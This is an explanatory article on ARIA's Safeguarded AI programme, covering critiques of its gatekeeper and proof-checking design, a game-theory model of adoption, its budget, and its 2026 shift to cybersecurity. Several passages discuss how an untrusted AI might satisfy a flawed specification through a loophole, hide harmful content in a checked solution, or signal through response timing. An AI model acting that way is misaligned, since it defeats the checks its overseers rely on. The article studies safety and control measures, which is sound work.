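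The comparison with law is helpful but incomplete, because a proof checker can apply only what the drafters wrote, even in cases they did not foresee, where a judge could ask what they meant. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, raised the related objection that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved", since a proof would require a perfect account of everything the developers do not know. Dickson gives misinformation as an example of a harm that is hard to define. A rule against false content would miss a genuine photograph that misleads people because someone presents it out of context.

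Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once. Ammann's more practical answer is that a specification can list the conditions a particular system must never enter, such as a voltage outside a certain range, without defining harm in general. The backup controller described in the thesis also makes the verifier's task easier. AI tools can search for surprising cases that the specification allows, and outsiders can criticise the specification because its text is explicit.

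This answer is convincing for a power grid, where engineers already agree on most of the dangerous conditions, but less so for an AI that gives advice or designs new technology. Even with the backup controller, somebody still has to say which conditions are safe to return to.

### Can AI find the proofs?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks it is hopeless to reason formally about the weights of a modern AI model, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Even a small language model is far too large for verification tools. Those tools may also treat the weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them, which can cause errors.

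Ammann largely agrees, but says that the plan never required proofs about large models. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, added in a comment under her reply that the gatekeeper checks only the proof submitted with each solution, however the large model found it. This answers the objection for plans and designs, which people can write in a form that is easy to check, but only partly answers it for Dalrymple's thesis, which also called for a neural network to control equipment directly. That network would be smaller and easier to verify, but somebody would still have to verify it, in advance or while it ran.

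The critics were less worried about the search for proofs. Dickson accepted that AI would help find them and expected the difficulties to come earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann noted that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Omohundro predicted that AI theorem proving and the automatic writing of verified software would soon be powerful and widely available.

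Better proof search would not answer Dickson's main objection. A benchmark problem comes with an exact statement to prove, and no measurement of the physical world could make that statement wrong, but a gatekeeper's developers have to write the statement themselves. Proofs about neural networks may also be difficult in a different way, because they can require checking a huge number of separate cases, with no elegant argument that covers them all.

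Dickson expected AI to give major help with modelling only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. He argued that experts have already spent millions of hours on these models, and that an AGI would by definition only match an expert. Ammann thought ordinary AI assistants could speed up modelling much as they had sped up programming, provided people could still audit the result. But if an AI writes a model faster than people can read it, the time needed for auditing will limit how much faster the work can go.

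### Does the danger just move into another component?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised this problem with Drexler, whose open agency model also divides the work among separate AI systems. Soares expected that either the separate systems would lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful, and so achieve little, or one of them would have enough of it to contain "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)".

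Dalrymple addressed the objection in the comments on his post and accepted the second outcome. He said that the dangerous component is in step 2 of his plan, where developers train a policy inside the world model, and that formal specifications and model checking point it at the right goal. He also accepted that he was avoiding the central problem of alignment, if that meant building a system to which humanity could happily defer forever.

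A commenter replied that the central problem was the narrower one of building a system that learns enough new things to do something impressive in the real world, without killing anyone. The commenter suspected that this learning would happen in step 1, when AI helps to build the world model, and warned that plans of this sort risk "playing shell games" with the source of their power. Dalrymple answered that step 1 would mostly organise existing science, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, in step 2. Whether his answer holds depends on how much new science the task requires. A grid controller needs almost none, but a system meant to end the acute risk period might need a lot.

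Another commenter summarised part of the plan using a popular example in alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI to put strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. The developers write a logical statement whose proof would yield a policy that does exactly this, and an untrusted AI searches for the proof. The world model is a set of possible models, and the hope is that for any harmful trick the AI might try, at least one model in the set shows the harm, so the proof fails. The set must not be so broad that proofs for harmless policies fail too.

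The same commenter pointed out that finding such a policy may amount to building and aligning an AGI, and that the AI doing the search is, in effect, also searching for flaws in the statement. The second difficulty becomes more serious as AI improves, because a better prover is also likely to be better at finding an unintended way to satisfy a badly written specification. The commenter thought that if the idea worked, there should be a toy example to demonstrate it, and Dalrymple agreed to put one on his list.

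Ammann addresses the related risk that an AI could hide something harmful in a solution that passes every check. She would also require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, so it would communicate at most one bit of information. Readers noted that it might still send signals through how long it takes to answer. The requirement is very restrictive because most engineering problems have many good solutions, although Ammann would allow a limited amount of choice.

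Jacob Cannell, who had his own proposal for testing AI in simulations, suggested in the original thread that developers use simulated worlds to train AIs that care about people. His method gives no proof of good behaviour but should be ready sooner. Dalrymple told another reader that he too would prefer AIs that people could trust as moral agents, if there were time to build them.

### Would rivals adopt it?

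A safe method does little good if competitors ignore it. Dalrymple analysed this in an appendix to his thesis as a game between two players. Each can follow the mainstream approach or agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with a mainstream AI that causes no accident is worth 1. The safe approach gives up most of AI's economic value for T years and recovers all of it afterwards. If a₀ is the share that players keep in the meantime, the share of long-run value that survives is:

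a = g + a₀(1 − g), where g = 1.0533^(−T)

The discount rate of 5.33% was the US federal funds rate when Dalrymple wrote. If the restriction lasts ten years, g is 0.595, so 59.5% of the long-run value comes after the tenth year. The first ten years account for the other 40.5%, and players keep 16.9% of that. In total, players keep 0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405, or about 66%, of the long-run value.

The same formula gives the following results for the three situations that Dalrymple plotted:

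| Situation | Years of restriction | Value kept meanwhile | Long-run value that survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 66% |

In a simplified version of the game where the safe approach never causes an accident, each player gets about 0.66 if both choose it for ten years. A player who defects to the mainstream approach will almost certainly win the race, but Dalrymple gives that approach a 50% chance of an accident, so defecting is worth only 0.5 on average and neither player gains by it. But a player who expects the other to race does better by racing too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation is best for everyone but only if each player trusts the other to cooperate. Dalrymple hoped that a scientific consensus about the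 safe approach would create that trust.

This result depends mainly on the length of the restriction and the accident probability. The 16.9% matters much less, because 59.5% of the value would survive ten years even if players kept nothing in the meantime. Dalrymple chose the 50% as the least confident assumption, halfway between a certain accident and none, not as an estimate of the real risk. In the simplified version, cooperation is stable only if the accident probability is above 34%. A developer who puts it at 10% would expect 0.9 from breaking the agreement, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where each player defects although both would do better by cooperating. Dalrymple's sensitivity chart shows the same change at low accident risks. Real developers disagree widely about this probability, and there are more than two of them, so one developer who thinks the risk is low could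 be enough to restart the race.

Critics also doubted the plan's economics and politics. Hatfield-Dodds expected machine learning to outperform explicitly written and verified software at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thought that limiting AI to tools would not last, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. A reviewer sympathetic to the plan, writing later under Kolly and Segerie's explanation of it, called international coordination "an even bigger bottleneck than I thought".

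Rivals would also need to trust each other's certificates. Dickson asks how an inspector could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but rivals would also have to develop and trust them.

The designers of the Gaia Network shared many of Dalrymple's aims but objected to building the system from the top down. Their project, which LessWrong's topic page calls a variant of an open agency architecture, would work more like the web. Farmers, companies and scientists would each maintain models of what they know best, and users would choose the models that predicted well. The designers doubted that a scientific collaboration like CERN could grow a thousandfold to model everything. They also asked who would deploy the original plan's many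 policies, and whether it implied "a planned economy all the way down".

They had built a prototype for land management and demonstrated it with a conservation group in Colombia. They argued that businesses would join because better predictions are profitable. This is a more believable route to adoption than a treaty between governments. But Gaia relies on users to find and correct bad models over time, and it offers no guarantee against an irreversible first mistake. The ARIA programme avoided part of the objection by starting with narrow applications, where a single grid operator or phone company can adopt the method without waiting for the rest of the world.

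## How the £59 million programme was run and changed, 2024 to 2026

ARIA had launched Safeguarded AI by 11 April 2024, when The Next Web (2024) reported on it. ARIA's announcement is now dated 12 November 2024, probably because the agency later relaunched its website. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Budget, awards and spending

The £59 million is a budget, the amount that ARIA set aside for the whole programme. ARIA awards money from it by signing funding agreements with research teams, and spends the money as the teams do the work. These are the main sums that ARIA announced:

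| Part of the programme | Amount | Recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TA1.1, theory | No total published; one Oxford award was £682,000 | At least 18 projects |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3, software and user interfaces | £14.2 million offered | Three to six teams expected |
| TA2 Phase 1, planning a machine learning organisation | £1 million offered | Up to five teams |
| TA2 Phase 2, running that organisation | £18 million planned | None; ARIA cancelled the award |
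| TA3 Phase 1, first applications | £5.4 million offered | Nine teams |
| Cybersecurity applications (2026) | £22 million awarded | Eight projects |

The theory teams are developing the language that people and AI systems will use to describe world models, safety specifications and proofs. ARIA wants the work to end in a single document, about as long as a dissertation, that defines this language. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams at Oxford, Edinburgh, Birmingham and University College London, along with some independent researchers. Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian theory influenced the original proposal, also received an award. Her project and at least six others have closed.

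In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple expected these researchers to reconsider their problems every quarter or even every month, and proposed to judge them largely by how much they built on each other's work.

The software call closed in April 2025, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, which publicises research funding. A separate strand, TA1.4, pays social scientists, economists and lawyers to study how people should agree on acceptable risks and govern the technology.

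ARIA spent little at first. By the end of March 2025 it had approved seven programmes worth £471 million, and Safeguarded AI accounted for an eighth of that sum. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) records £219 million in programme agreements signed that year, but only £16.5 million in research spending. Even if all of that spending had gone to Safeguarded AI, it would have been 28% of the programme's budget. The following year ARIA's research spending rose to £128.5 million, and by March 2026 its active research agreements totalled £514.1 million. These figures cover the whole agency, so they do not show how much Safeguarded AI has spent.

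### SAILS and pharmaceutical supply chains

Teams had until 2 October 2024 to apply for the first applications funding, according to Funds for Companies' *ARIA Funding Call for Safeguarded AI (United Kingdom)*. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams had won awards, two of them led by Oxford. Participants included AstraZeneca and the AI company Mind Foundry. ARIA paid them to find out what users needed, collect data and draft models by hand, because the programme's tools did not exist yet.

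One of the nine, SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), studies how medicines get from factories to patients. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH, lead the project. Supply chains fit Dalrymple's criteria well because people understand each step, and the difficulty comes from the number of steps. A planner can work out by hand how much of one drug to keep in one warehouse, but struggles with thousands of products, factories and delivery routes.

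The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. Interviews matter here because somebody has to decide which failures a specification should cover. Suppose, for illustration, that a distributor wants this guarantee:

P(any hospital runs out of the drug within 90 days) < 1 in 1,000

An AI could meet this requirement by sending far too much stock to hospitals, where some of it would expire while pharmacies ran short. Someone who manages drug deliveries would probably spot this loophole, which a mathematician might miss.

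SAILS then built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified the most promising-looking uses of Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's programme page, the team is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. The page does not report a verified controller or a proved limit on risk, which is reasonable at this stage, but ARIA later dropped the call meant to fund the next stage.

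### Cancelling the £18 million award

ARIA originally planned to give the programme's largest award, nearly a third of the budget, to a single organisation that would do TA2's machine learning work. It envisioned a secure facility that would contain powerful AI and release only narrower systems with mathematical guarantees.

ARIA opened Phase 1 on 2 April 2025 and paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The Phase 2 call followed on 25 June and was open to everyone. Applicants had to create or run a non-profit organisation in the UK that met the thesis's conditions on security and governance. Companies and universities could set up a separate non-profit but could not host the work themselves. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other sources.

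Proposals could be up to 50 pages, with up to ten for the technical questions and 40 for the organisational ones. In one technical question, which now looks prescient, ARIA asked applicants to predict how far their results would improve over two years, taking into account general progress in AI. The grant would achieve little if most of that improvement would happen without it.

Dalrymple came to think this was the case. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, he recalled telling Ammann and Antony Rowstron, then ARIA's Chief Technology Officer, that they would probably select nobody. Rowstron replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible so late in the process, but he quickly agreed. They called Ilan Gur, then Chief Executive, who said, "Great, let's do it."

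ARIA has not given the date of the decision. Dalrymple said it came close to the 1 October application deadline, so ARIA probably made it several weeks before the interview appeared.

He gave the speed of AI progress as the reason. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, showed the same pattern. He therefore expected ordinary models to gain many of the abilities that TA2 was meant to develop. A few months earlier, ARIA's 2024–25 annual report had described the programme as laying the foundations for AI automation over the next 10 to 30 years.

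Later evidence supports his forecast. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay written for ARIA, describes how a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the proof language Lean. The AI had no special training in theorem proving. The team proved that for every file x:

decompress(compress(x)) = x

ARIA had planned to adapt models specially for this kind of work. But better commercial models do not replace everything in TA2. They do not provide a secure facility or a board that decides what to release, and a model that is good at writing proofs may itself be hard to verify.

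The cancellation also left gaps in TA1, because the TA2 organisation was supposed to approve the requirements for TA1's software in May 2026 and take over maintaining the code in autumn 2027. One of Ammann's open questions is now who will maintain that code after the programme ends.

ARIA used its discretion quickly and probably saved money. Dalrymple changed his mind about his own plan, and ARIA's leadership let him act on that before a two-year grant began. Some of the burden fell on applicants, who had been preparing long proposals and looking for outside funding. In 2024 Dalrymple had listed a different risk, that TA2 might not attract strong enough people. In the interview he attributed the expected lack of a winner to the falling value of the work, and did not criticise the applicants.

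### What Dalrymple said about AI risk

Dalrymple argued in November 2025 that the programme needed to have an effect sooner, because AI would change society sooner than he had expected. He was particularly worried about cyberattacks. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent data through dedicated wires but now send it over the internet, and AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks.

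He went further in an interview with the Guardian in early January 2026, while he was still Programme Director. He was worried about systems that could do everything people do to get things done in the world, but better. Jamaica Gleaner's *Expert warns about the safety risks posed by AI* (2026) reports his warning that such systems would outperform people in every area where people must stay ahead to keep control of civilisation and the planet. He thought people in government understood much less than the AI companies about coming breakthroughs.

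He also warned that "we may not have time to get ahead of it from a safety perspective", as quoted in Briefly's *'World may not have time' to prepare for AI safety risks*. The 2024 thesis had set out a more hopeful outlook, allowing up to 15 years in its most ambitious scenario to make superhuman AI safe to use freely.

Dalrymple predicted that AI would be able to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026). AI reached that point early, at least in programming. Ammann's thesis cites a test published in April in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The testers estimated that the job would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks.

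### From power grids to cybersecurity

Next, in an update from early 2026, ARIA dropped the planned Phase 2 call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment such as a power grid. Under the earlier schedule, ARIA would have chosen two to four application areas in July 2026 and had products or pilots in use by the end of 2027. Existing teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

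ARIA explained that AI progress had disproved one of the programme's founding hypotheses, "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can help people do both good and serious harm. Dalrymple had hoped to show companies that, instead of giving everyone access to such a system through a chatbot, they could keep it contained and let customers use only the verified systems it produced. If anyone can use the powerful AI directly, a gatekeeper protecting one power grid does not stop a criminal from using the same AI elsewhere.

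The failed hypothesis was about how companies release AI. ARIA had not yet tried a gatekeeper in a real organisation, and it did not say one could not work. TA3 was meant to refute the claim that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway. ARIA dropped the planned test because mainstream AI was spreading so fast, and that spread is some evidence for the claim.

Dalrymple became the programme's Technical Advisor in spring 2026, and Ammann succeeded him as Programme Director. On 30 April, ARIA described the change as recent but did not give the exact date. It said Dalrymple had decided to move after establishing the programme's technical foundations, and that Ammann had "effectively been running Safeguarded AI alongside davidad". The handover did not affect the TA1 teams' contracts, funding or objectives. Both major changes of direction came before the handover, so a new director's preferences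 cannot explain them.

### The May 2026 thesis

Ammann set out the new plan in version 2.0 of the programme thesis, published in May 2026. She wrote that AI had advanced faster than expected, so the £18 million for machine learning would go to TA1 instead. She also wrote that an international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely to be reached in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient.

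| | 2024 goals | 2026 goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Testing cannot show that powerful AI is safe | People cannot check software as fast as AI writes it |
| Wider aim | A consensus that developers can and should use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees | Software, hardware and infrastructure that are harder to break |
| Tools (TA1) | A language, proof checker and interface, mainly for modelling and controlling physical systems | A broader toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents can write and check proofs |
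| Machine learning (old TA2) | One secure organisation that adapts frontier models and trains verifiable controllers | Cancelled; teams use the models that AI companies develop |
| Applications (old TA3, now TA2) | An organisation using a safeguarded AI in its actual operations | Verified software first, with physical systems and scientific models later |
| Value of each application | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year | The same |
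| Agreement on acceptable risk | A process for stakeholders, first in TA2 and then in TA1 | Still in TA1 |

The plans for TA1 are more ambitious than before. Today's proof software was designed for people, and Ammann wants a database in which thousands of AI agents could work at once. For example, one agent might prove that a firewall never lets blocked traffic through, while another changes how the firewall handles a certain kind of message. Ordinary version control might merge the proof and the change without reporting a conflict, because they are in different files. The new database would accept the change only if the proof still held, and would otherwise identify the requirement it broke.

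People would spend most of their time checking the specifications, and Ammann's team is looking for ways to show them surprising cases and hidden assumptions.

Under the new thesis, the programme also depends partly on AI being trustworthy, although it was meant to reduce the need for such trust. Dalrymple had designed the gatekeeper to work even with an untrusted AI. Ammann keeps the trusted checker, but writes that how much help AI can give "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". One of her open questions is whether frontier models will remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030.

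### The eight cybersecurity projects

ARIA opened a cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026, with about £20 million available. On one track, Blue Teams would build important software components and prove that they had certain security properties. A Red Team, with £2 million to £3 million, would try to break into them. The Blue Teams would work in eight-week cycles so they could respond quickly to what the Red Team found.

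ARIA later awarded £22 million to eight projects, an average of £2.75 million each. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also opened a rolling call for more Blue Teams, offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, with a cut-off on 31 October.

If TA1 received the whole £18 million from the cancelled award, the announced sums now exceed £59 million. That £18 million, the £22 million and the three smaller calls with published totals add up to £60.6 million, not counting the theory projects or TA1.4. In that case, either ARIA awarded less than it offered in some calls, or the budget is now larger than the published figure.

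Formal verification is much easier to apply to software than to the physical world. Engineers can write down exactly what a compression program should do, as in the zlib proof, and the program is already a mathematical object. DARPA's HACMS programme, which Fisher created, set a strong precedent. Its verified software, including a small operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a helicopter that could carry a crew. Such proofs have taken too much expert work for large programs, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this.

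A proof about software still depends on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker. The Red Team tests those assumptions directly. The 2024 plan had no equally simple way to test the assumptions in a model of an epidemic or a national grid. The change of subject therefore avoids much of the critics' objection to world models without answering it.

### Fast steering or a lost aim?

On a favourable reading, ARIA worked as intended. Dalrymple built the programme around a forecast of AI progress, and when AI advanced faster than forecast, he stopped the largest award before the money was committed. ARIA's 2025–26 annual report lists the change among several that the agency made to its research in response to early lessons. Cybersecurity had become urgent, and verified software can protect people without any agreement from AI companies.

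The less favourable reading is that ARIA kept the mathematics and set aside most of the alignment plan. The 2024 programme was meant to show how people could safely use an AI more capable than themselves. Most of the new funding for applications goes to using AI to secure ordinary software. ARIA has also moved the programme from "Mathematics for Safe AI", the opportunity space that Dalrymple created, to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", which covers secure dealings among people, devices and AI agents.

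The programme has kept some of its original aims and work. Dalrymple's first thesis already included making society resilient to rogue AI, and a theory project at Oxford on certifying AI agents is still active. Ammann also wants to return to AI controllers for physical systems once the tools improve. But ARIA has largely abandoned the central aim. It no longer plans to fund the secure organisation that would have trained verifiable AI, and it has given up on timely international agreement about gatekeepers.

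Ammann is considering another applications call in 2027. If ARIA uses it to return to physical systems, the teams will have less than a year before the programme ends, which is very little time to get a verified controller into a working power grid.
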